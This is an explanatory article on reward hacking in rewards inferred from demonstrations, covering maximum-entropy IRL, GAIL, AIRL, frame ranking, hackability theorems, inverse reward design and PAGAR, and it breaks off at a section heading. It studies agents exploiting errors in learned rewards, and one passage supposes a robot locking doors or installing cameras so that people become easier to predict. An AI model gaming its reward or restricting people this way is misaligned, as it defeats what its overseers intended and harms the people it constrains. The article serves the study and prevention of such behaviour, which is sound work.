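# Reward hacking in rewards inferred from observation and imitation, and how to prevent it

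## How does an agent infer a reward from behaviour it observes?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. For many tasks, people can show what they want far more easily than they can write a formula for the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task, and estimates a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. An agent can then train on this estimate. Because the estimate has errors, the agent sometimes learns behaviour that scores well on it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

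### States, actions and rewards in a small house

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the robot can move between any two rooms in one step. The *state* is everything relevant about the present moment, here the robot's location and which rooms are still dirty. An *action* is something the robot can do next, like moving or cleaning. A *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this policy. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ might be 1 for cleaning a dirty room and 0 for anything else. A *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. The *return* is the total of these discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that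 starts in the bedroom and cleans the bedroom, the kitchen and then the attic gets rewards at steps 0, 2 and 4, so its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47.

One more quantity does most of the work in the theory. The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid \pi)$$

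For the robot above, cleaning the kitchen while the attic is still dirty has an occupancy of 0.81, and cleaning the kitchen as the last dirty room has an occupancy of 0, because that never happens. The return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every possible reward. This is why many imitation methods try to match the expert's occupancy measure, because an agent that matched it exactly would earn the expert's return without needing to know the expert's reward.

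### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, uses no reward. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Its known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake takes the agent into a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where its next action is worse. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance on a simulated humanoid, although it needed fewer demonstrations than their own method on a simple reaching task.

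A policy trained by behavioural cloning can fail badly, but it can't hack a reward because its training doesn't use one. If a robot trained this way drifts into a corner and stays there, it has wrongly predicted what the demonstrator would do. Its training didn't push it to search for corners that score well.

Cloning also requires the expert's actions, and a video of somebody mopping a floor does not include their muscle commands. Learning from states or images alone is called imitation from observation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) tested a workaround in which the agent first explores on its own and learns which action leads from one state to the next. It then uses that model to infer the expert's missing actions and clones them. This did well at keeping a double pendulum upright but poorly at hopping and walking. Torabi et al.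 suspect that early deviations in those two tasks kept the agent from learning the later part.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring a reward runs into trouble straight away, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by picking, among all the distributions over paths that fit the demonstrations, the one that expresses no further preferences. They described each path $\zeta$ by its feature counts $f_\zeta$ (for the robot, say, the number of kitchens cleaned and metres driven) and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these. For an environment without randomness, the probability of a path is then

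$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The expert need not be perfect, since worse paths keep some probability.

Fitting means choosing the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the average counts expected under the model. If the expert cleans the kitchen more often than the model does, fitting raises the weight on kitchens. At the best fit the two averages are equal, and Ziebart and colleagues conclude that the learner is then guaranteed to perform as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are. This guarantee depends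 on the true reward being a weighted sum of the chosen features. It fails if, for example, the expert also cared about not waking the baby and no feature records noise.

They applied the model to taxi driving in Pittsburgh, using GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks and 22 features of roads and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. They fitted the model over a limited class of reasonably good paths, partly to make fitting faster, but a robot that learns by trial and error isn't restricted to such a class.

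Later work uses a version of the same idea that handles random environments properly. Ho and Ermon write it with a cost $c$, which is a reward with its sign flipped:

$$\max_{c}\Big(\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]$$

The inner part finds the policy that does best under a given cost function, with an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$ for varied choices. The outer part looks for the cost function under which the expert $\pi_E$ compares most favourably with that policy. Each candidate cost function requires running reinforcement learning again, so the procedure takes a lot of computation.

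Ho and Ermon then proved that inferring a cost in this way and training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. Without any penalty on complicated cost functions, the match is exact. An exact match is a problem when there are only a handful of demonstrations, because most pairs of state and action then have an observed frequency of zero, and the learner would have to avoid all of them just because the expert happened not to visit them.

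### Adversarial imitation

Their practical answer, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), replaces the exact match with a contest. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy trains to fool it. Papers disagree on which side gets the label 1, and Ho and Ermon give it to the policy. In the formulas below, $D(s,a)$ is always the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. The discriminator then maximises

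$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

Training repeats three steps. The policy acts for a while, the discriminator takes a step towards separating the new behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy takes a limited step towards higher reward, where the reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$. Other methods use $\log D$ or $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward. The choice matters because the sign of the reward alone can push an agent to prolong an episode or end it early.

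The best possible discriminator has a simple form, which *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives as

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}$$

If the expert starts by cleaning the kitchen three times as often as the robot does, $D^*$ is 0.75 for that choice and the GAIL reward is 1.39. If the robot does it three times as often as the expert, $D^*$ is 0.25 and the reward drops to 0.29. So the reward measures whether the robot does something too rarely or too often compared with the expert, and doesn't separately measure whether the kitchen is clean. Against this discriminator, the policy in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a standard distance between distributions. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes the method this way. On most of the harder simulated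 tasks in Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance with every amount of data they tried.

When the imitation succeeds completely, $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is the same for every action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) for a similar reason does not count GAIL as fully a form of IRL. Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a particular shape so that something reusable is left at the end:

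$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The policy's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, equals $f - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. Because the policy's probabilities are in a separate term, $f$ can stay informative even when $D$ gives the same output everywhere. The two $h$ terms in $f$ are meant to absorb credit for merely getting closer to a good state, leaving $g$ to represent the reward itself. If the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant, given a mild technical condition on how states connect. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the condition that the reward depend only on the state. This rules out realistic cases such as a household that minds how roughly the robot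 opens a door, since its reward depends on actions too.

To learn from demonstrations without actions, Torabi and colleagues kept the GAIL loop but had the discriminator classify state transitions, $D(s,s')$. In their version, GAIfO, the policy tries to match how often the expert moves from one state to another. They acknowledge that this changes the aim, since several policies can produce the same transitions and the agent only has to have the same effect on its surroundings as the expert. For video, the discriminator takes three consecutive frames, because a single image shows no velocity. In their simulations, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL without access to the actions. From images alone it fell short of the expert, but it matched an agent trained on the same images with the true reward, so the shortfall is probably due to information missing from the images.

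### Rewards from the order of video frames

The third family asks a more modest thing of the demonstrations. In a video of someone competently cleaning a kitchen, later frames usually show a cleaner kitchen. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, turn this into a reward by training a network $u(s)$ to say which of two frames from the same video came later. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, the probability that frame $s_i$ comes after frame $s_j$ is

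$$P(s_i \succ s_j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)}+e^{u(s_j)}}$$

The video itself supplies the right answers, so no one has to label them. With the score of the starting frame set to zero, the probability that a state is further along than the start is $p(s) = 1/(1+e^{-u(s)})$, and $\log p(s)$ serves as the reward. This gives the agent feedback on its progress at every step, which is a practical advantage over a reward that arrives only at the end. It assumes that good executions move steadily forward, which may not hold for a task that requires making a mess before clearing it up.

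The larger problem is that the ranker trains only on expert frames. None of these frames shows a rug pulled over the dirt, so training doesn't determine that image's score, which could be high. Yang and colleagues expect a policy trained on the ranking alone to exploit such states, so they add a penalty for straying from the states the expert visits. They estimate this penalty with a GAIL-style discriminator $D(s)$. The combined objective rewards each state with $\log p(s) + \alpha\,[\log D(s) - \log(1-D(s))]$, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight.

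### Frozen and retrained rewards

In that sum, the ranker is fully trained before the policy starts training, while the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's behaviour. All the methods so far can be divided in the same way, by whether the learned reward is fixed before policy training or keeps changing during it.

| Method | Evidence from the expert | Reward for the policy | While the policy trains |
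|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | features of whole paths | $\theta^\top f_s$ for each state | usually frozen after fitting |
| GAIL | states and actions | $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ | retrained |
| AIRL | states and actions | $f(s,a,s') - \log\pi(a\mid s)$ | retrained; $g$ can be frozen later and reused |
| GAIfO | successive states | $-\log(1-D(s,s'))$ | retrained |
| Frame ranking alone | order of frames | $\log p(s)$ | frozen |
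| Rank2Reward | order of frames, and the frames themselves | $\log p(s) + \alpha \log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$ | ranker frozen, discriminator retrained |

A frozen reward keeps the same errors throughout training. If it overrates the rug, the policy has as many attempts to find that error as the designer can pay for. The designer can't detect the problem from the reward's own score, because the score rises as the policy gets better at exploiting the error.

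Retraining the discriminator can correct the reward. Once the robot starts pulling rugs over dirt, those states enter the discriminator's training data as examples of non-expert behaviour, and their reward falls. But retraining also causes problems. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a *local* cost function. Its output compares the expert with one particular policy and becomes outdated as that policy changes. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reuses old experience, so it recomputes the reward of every stored step with the latest discriminator each time it trains on that step. A rising score is also hard to interpret when the reward keeps changing, since the policy may have improved or the discriminator may have got worse. And the discriminator learns to separate the expert's data from the policy's, rather than to judge whether the floor is clean, so it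 labels the policy's successes "not expert" along with its failures.

Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL can learn a usable reward for most standard simulated tasks from as few as 200 expert transitions, but the policy may need up to 25 million transitions of its own before it converges. The reward model therefore scores almost everything the policy does during training on the basis of only a few expert examples.

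### When a high score counts as hacking

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. Call the reward that the agent trains on the proxy, and the reward that captures what people want the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

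In their cleaning example, which leaves out discounting, cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe here, because it never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms, though it sometimes ranks two sets equally when their true rewards differ. This result depends on the robot having only a few options. If every randomised policy is allowed, hardly any proxy is safe.

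Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, here the inferred reward and the true one, and training may never lead to actual hacking. Reward hacking occurs when the inferred reward rises while the agent's behaviour becomes worse or unintended under the true reward. A robot that scores badly on both rewards has failed to learn, rather than hacked the inferred reward.

The definition doesn't specify the true reward. When a robot learns from demonstrations, the true reward could naturally be for behaving like the expert or for accomplishing what the expert was accomplishing. A robot that matches the expert exactly in an unchanged house does both. If the match is inexact or the house changes, the robot can easily do one without the other.

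Fu and colleagues tested whether inferred rewards still work when the surroundings change. They inferred rewards from demonstrations in a small maze where the way to the goal led around the left of a wall. They then froze the rewards, moved the wall so that the only way led around the right, and trained new policies. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions led the agent to imitate the expert's old route, which no longer reached the goal. In a second test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never used. It scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL learned by imitation.

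Close imitation can also fail to satisfy the owner when the house hasn't changed. Suppose a demonstration takes 200 steps and the owner counts the job as done only if the robot empties its dust box at the last one. A robot that copies the first 199 steps perfectly and then does something else differs from the expert in half a percent of its undiscounted visits, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their visit distributions is half a percent of its maximum. By the measure that GAIL minimises, this is an excellent imitation, even though the robot hasn't emptied the dust box. A robot that cleans all three rooms in an order the expert never used and then empties the box would satisfy the owner, but a good discriminator would give it a lower score.

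## Why can a reward that explains the demonstrations still be exploited?

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so we can't tell from recordings which one the expert had in mind. Often this does no harm, because a robot trained on any of them would do the task. It becomes a problem when the rewards match on everything in the demonstrations but differ on something the robot can do later.

### Two explanations of one walk

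An expert starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor with a door in cell 5. She has four steps, and at each step she can press "left", "right" or "stay". She presses "right" four times and reaches the door. One reward that explains her walk gives 1 for each step that ends at the door. Another gives 1 for each press of "right". Her walk earns 1 under the door reward and 4 under the move-right reward, and no other sequence of presses earns as much under either.

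If we move the door to cell 3 and train a new robot on the door reward, it presses "right" twice and then stays where it is, which earns 3. A robot trained on the move-right reward walks past the door to the end of the corridor, which earns 4. If the expert wanted to be at the door, the second robot is hacking its reward, because walking past the door instead of stopping there raises the inferred reward from 2 to 4 and lowers the true reward from 3 to 1. This happens even though nothing went wrong in training and the inferred reward fits every demonstration.

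A reward of 1 for being in cell 5 also explains the walk and sends the robot past the moved door. Fu and colleagues made the reward depend only on the state. Doing that here would rule out "press right" but not "be in cell 5". In their maze, the wall moved but the goal stayed in the same place.

### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards an observer can't tell apart, even with unlimited data. This depends on the *behavioural model*, which is the learner's assumption about how the expert's behaviour follows from her reward. They study three common models, in which the expert is optimal, is *Boltzmann-rational*, or maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the version of maximum-entropy IRL for random environments. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks each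 action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better action.

An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about her reward than a perfect one, who would behave the same way in the original corridor under the door reward and the move-right reward. Suppose the expert stays put by accident on her first step, so she can't reach the door in the three steps she has left. From then on, a Boltzmann-rational expert would press buttons at random under the door reward, but would mostly keep pressing "right" under the move-right reward.

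For the two models with noisy experts, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce identical behaviour exactly when they differ by some combination of two kinds of change. One is *potential shaping*. It takes any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and sets

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole path the extra terms cancel, because each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount:

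$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

So every policy's return shifts by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. In the corridor, suppose the door is back in cell 5, the agent runs forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the reward is still 1 for each step that ends at the door. Walking to the door and staying there returns 7.29, and staying in cell 1 returns 0. If $\Phi$ is minus the cell number, the shaped reward is −0.8 for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 and +0.1 for staying in cell 1, so the expert appears to dislike going to the door. But both returns rise by 1, to 8.29 and 1, so the gap is still 7.29.

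This only works while the discount stays the same. If somebody trains a less patient robot on that shaped reward, with $\gamma = 0.5$, walking to the door returns −1.05 and staying in cell 1 returns 0.2, so the robot never leaves cell 1. On the unshaped door reward, it would still have walked to the door, because walking returns 0.25 and staying returns 0.

The other kind of change moves reward between the possible next states of an action without altering the average:

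$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_2(s,a,s')\big] \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Skalse and Abate call this $S'$-redistribution. It includes arbitrary changes to the reward of transitions that never happen. Pressing "right" in cell 3 always leads to cell 4, so a reward of 100 for pressing "right" in cell 3 and landing in cell 1 fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of 0. Suppose someone then waxes the floor, and the robot slides back to cell 1 on one press in ten. Pressing "right" in cell 3 is now worth 10 on average, and the robot earns more by repeatedly returning to cell 3 than by standing at the door.

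| Change to the reward | In the original environment | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | every policy keeps its rank | under a new discount |
| $S'$-redistribution | every policy keeps its rank | under new dynamics |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | the best policies stay best, but others can swap ranks | before training reaches the optimum, and under new dynamics or a new discount |

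Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, so a change in how the world responds to actions is a problem only for the other two rows. All three kinds of ambiguity remain if the learner assumes a perfect expert, but only the first two remain if it correctly assumes a noisy one. In the noisy case, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the original environment the same way the true reward does.

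Outside the original environment there is no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ in even one state, then for any behaviour the expert might show, there are two rewards that both explain it but conflict about as strongly as two rewards can in the new environment. They prove the same for a change of discount, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. These worst-case results show that the demonstrations don't rule out a terrible reward, such as the 100 for sliding backwards, but a particular algorithm may be unlikely to choose it. For example, an algorithm that favours simple rewards would be unlikely to give that slide a special reward.

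### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

So far we have assumed that the learner has the right model of the expert. In practice the model is always at least slightly wrong, because people get tired, plan badly and weight the near future oddly.

Some errors in the learner's model of the expert are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that if the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the learner has the wrong value for $\beta$, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, because the mistake only multiplies the reward by a constant. If the learner only needs the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any expert that takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the optimal ones most often. A model that assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any error.

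Errors about the discount factor are worse. Suppose an expert passes up a reward of 4 that is four steps away and takes a reward of 1 that is one step away. With a discount factor of 0.5 this is sensible, since the larger reward is worth only 0.5 to her. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will attribute her choice to preference instead of impatience, and infer that she values the nearer reward almost as much as the distant one, or more. A patient robot trained on that estimate may also take the nearer reward, although it would choose the distant one if it were trained on the expert's real reward.

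Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount or in the assumed dynamics can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The result holds for all three models and probably for most future ones. This is a problem because reinforcement learning researchers tend to pick the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

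Skalse and Abate also find that small errors in observing the expert's behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on experts who are nearly indifferent between everything. They say such experts are probably rare, so this result seems less worrying in practice than the ones about discounts and dynamics.

### Almost every inferred reward is hackable in principle

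Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if the two never rank two policies in opposite order. They prove that if the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, an inferred reward and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the reward depends only on the current step, and that every state is reachable. It makes no other assumption about how actions lead to new states.

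A policy's return is a sum of visit counts times rewards, so one can picture each policy as a point on a map and each reward as a compass direction in which the return rises steadily. If one reward rises to the north and the other to the north-east, a step to the west-north-west raises the return under the first reward and lowers it under the second. Such a step exists unless the two directions are the same. This argument only works if steps in every direction are possible. Skalse and colleagues show that they are for randomised policies, because a small region of policies corresponds to a region of visit counts without gaps.

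The two corridor rewards illustrate this. If the door is in cell 5 and the agent has four steps, only one plan without randomness reaches the door. That plan also has the most presses of "right", so the two rewards never rank two such plans in opposite order. A random policy that presses "right" with probability 0.7 at each step, and otherwise stays, reaches the door in 24% of attempts and presses "right" 2.8 times on average. A policy that always stops in cell 4 never reaches the door but presses "right" 3 times. The door reward is higher for the random policy and the move-right reward is higher for the one that stops short, so the pair is hackable once random policies are allowed.

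Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some pairs of rewards, like the corridor rewards, are unhackable without being equivalent. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, however, because both sets still leave room to change a policy slightly in any direction.

The theorem means that an inferred reward has to rank policies exactly right. Unlimited data and a correct model of a noisy expert would achieve that in the original environment. A real learner has a handful of recordings, so its reward is almost certainly hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then check the policy itself before deploying it.

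Skalse and colleagues also warn that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats a policy with a low inferred reward and a high true reward the same as the reverse, although the former is mostly harmless because training is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also counts disagreements of any size. Two rewards whose directions differ slightly are hackable, even though maximising one may lose almost no reward under the other. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weigh disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them. The theorem shows that an inferred reward can almost always go wrong somewhere, but it doesn't establish how often or how badly.

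### Inverse reward design

If several rewards fit the data equally well, an agent could consider all of them and act cautiously where they differ. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards that a person has written down. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on the maps she has in mind, none of which contain lava. Adding a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps, so her reward is evidence about how to behave there, but not about whether to avoid lava.

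The method assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of features, and it works as follows:

1. Plan in the training environment $\tilde M$ with the designer's weights $\tilde w$, and record the average feature counts $\tilde\phi$ of the resulting behaviour.
2. Give each possible set of true weights $w$ a probability that depends on how good this behaviour would be under $w$:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

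3. Draw a sample of weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ from this distribution.
4. In the new environment, choose the path $\xi$ with the best total when each state counts at its worst value among the samples:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Here $\beta$ expresses how much the robot trusts Alice's skill at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is its belief before seeing her reward. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for weights that would make any behaviour look good. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by using a sample of possible rewards or by pretending that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$ and running maximum-entropy IRL on them. The second approximation makes the link to demonstrations explicit because it replaces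 the written reward with the behaviour it produces.

In the last step, the worst case depends on where zero is set, even though rewards are only meaningful relative to each other. If the features are coded so that one option scores 0 under all weights, a cautious planner will choose it unless the alternative is better under every sample. So the method first subtracts a reference value. In a preliminary comparison, the average feature counts from the training environment worked best as the reference. Taking the worst case separately in each state also worked better than taking it once for the whole path, probably because a small sample rarely contains a single set of weights that gives every state on the path a low reward.

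The experiments use a grid world called Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps add 5% lava. In one version, the robot has a feature for lava that was always zero in training. In another, which models reward hacking, the robot has two sensors that agree during training, but on the test maps one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally can head for the lava if it relies on the wrong sensor. A robot that uses inverse reward design recognises that Alice's reward could just as well have relied on the other sensor, so it goes to a target that both sensors agree on. In both versions, the robot using inverse reward design ran into lava less often than the literal robot.

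The harder versions describe each cell with 50 numbers, whose distribution depends on the terrain, and have no separate feature for lava. When the reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, inverse reward design worked about as well as before. When the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier, all methods did much worse. The classifier labelled some lava cells as targets, which discarded the information that they looked strange before the robot reasoned about rewards.

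Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect asking the designer about doubtful cases to be more useful than always assuming the worst. The method also needs the true reward, or something near it, to be among the weighted sums it considers, and it has to solve planning problems during inference, which was feasible for a small grid.

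### Training against a set of rewards

Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider several candidate rewards during training. They assume that most tasks have acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, and that a policy needn't be optimal to be acceptable. They call a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Since nobody knows which rewards are task-aligned, they keep any reward under which the best possible policy beats the expert by no more than a chosen margin, whereas ordinary IRL would keep only the reward that fits best.

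Their method, PAGAR, then looks for the policy with the smallest *regret* under the least favourable candidate. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best return available under the same reward:

$$\min_{\pi_P}\;\max_{r\,\in\,\text{candidates}}\Big[\max_{\pi_A}J_r(\pi_A)-J_r(\pi_P)\Big]$$

The policy being trained, $\pi_P$, is the *protagonist*, and $\pi_A$, the *antagonist*, is a second policy whose only purpose is to estimate the best available return. Training repeats these steps:

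1. Run both policies and collect their behaviour.
2. Train the antagonist to maximise the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using its own experience and, after reweighting, the antagonist's.
4. Change the reward so that the antagonist outscores the protagonist by more, with a penalty if the reward no longer explains the demonstrations within the margin.
5. Adjust the size of that penalty.

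Suppose the door and move-right rewards are the only candidates in the corridor with the door moved to cell 3. Their best possible returns are 3 and 4, respectively.

| Plan | Door reward | Move-right reward | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, stay, stay | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| right, right, right, right | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| right, right, stay, right | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The plan with the smallest worst-case regret stops at the door for a moment and then walks on. If the expert wanted to be at the door, this is better than ignoring the door and worse than staying. Hedging limits the damage from picking the wrong reward but doesn't reveal which reward is right. A second demonstration with the door somewhere else would reveal that straight away, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity.

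In the original environment, copying the expert keeps the regret within the margin under every candidate, so the protagonist always has a safe option. Zhou and Li's proof that PAGAR finds an acceptable policy also requires that the candidates include task-aligned rewards that separate good policies from bad ones by a wide gap, and that some policy close to the demonstrations has low regret under all candidates. They think the gap is more likely to be wide for tasks that either succeed or fail, like reaching a goal. The margin is hard to choose. If it's too small, the set may contain no task-aligned reward, and if it's too large, no policy does well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small margin and adjusting it according to how well the agent does, which requires some way of judging success other than the inferred reward.

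The PAGAR experiments used small grid mazes in which the agent sees only the area in front of it and scores only if it reaches the goal. PAGAR was added to GAIL and to VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use. With ten demonstrations, both combinations learned good policies from less experience than GAIL and VAIL needed alone. With a single demonstration, PAGAR still sped up VAIL. In another test, agents were given ten demonstrations from one maze and trained in three others with different layouts. The versions with PAGAR did better there than GAIL, VAIL and a third imitation method.

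On simulated walking robots, PAGAR matched an existing IRL method in the same number of iterations or fewer. In a test without new exploration, adding PAGAR to the RECOIL method raised the average score over four runs from 113 to 121 for a four-legged robot, from 81 to 93 for a running robot, and from 107 to 111 for a hopping robot, though the running robot's baseline varied a lot. A two-legged walker stayed at 108.

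The maze transfer is the most relevant of these results, because ambiguity in the inferred reward should harm performance when the layout changes. But all of the results measure the agent's final performance. Zhou and Li don't report cases in which a plain method's inferred reward rose while its true performance fell, so the improvements could come from less hacking or from better training.

### Is imitation safer?

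Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward. The usual argument is that an imitator is trained only to match a set of recordings, so the closest it gets to reward hacking is overfitting, which is fairly benign. Skalse and Abate make the related point that if imitation is the only aim, it doesn't matter whether the inferred reward captures what the expert wanted, as long as it helps the agent behave like her.

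One objection is that an agent acting in the world could make people easier to imitate. It might accept a poor score for a while to fill the house with cameras or restrict what people can do, because it could then predict them better. Whether training encourages this depends on what the agent has to match.

Behavioural cloning doesn't encourage reward hacking, because its loss is computed from fixed recordings. Nobody in the recordings installs cameras, so the loss treats installing them as an error, and influencing what people do later doesn't change the recordings. A cloned policy might still have picked up a goal of its own during training, but that's a different problem from reward hacking.

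Suppose instead that a robot earns 1 whenever it does what a person, asked at that moment, would choose in its place. It guesses correctly 70% of the time. If it spent ten steps locking doors, the person would have only one sensible choice left, and the robot would always guess correctly. With a discount of 0.99, carrying on as before returns 70, while locking the doors first returns about 90, even if the robot earns nothing in the meantime. With a discount of 0.9, carrying on returns 7 and locking the doors returns only 3.5. So the objection is right about this kind of imitation if the agent looks far enough ahead. The robot would be unlikely to find ten unrewarded steps in the right order by trial and error, but an agent that understood how its reward worked could plan them.

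Adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL use fixed recordings of the expert, so the agent can't improve its score by changing what the expert does. But the agent learns by trial and error against an estimated reward, and it can find behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Saying that a method only matches data is therefore a good defence of cloning against the charge of reward hacking, but a weaker defence of GAIL, because the discriminator must learn to reject each such behaviour after the agent finds it.

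## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed inferred reward?

We can often predict before training which of a fixed reward's mistakes will matter, using only a sample of the starting policy's behaviour and the scores it gets. This is possible because the mistakes don't change during training, and the starting policy already shows many of the behaviours that training will choose among.

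### Which behaviours become more common?

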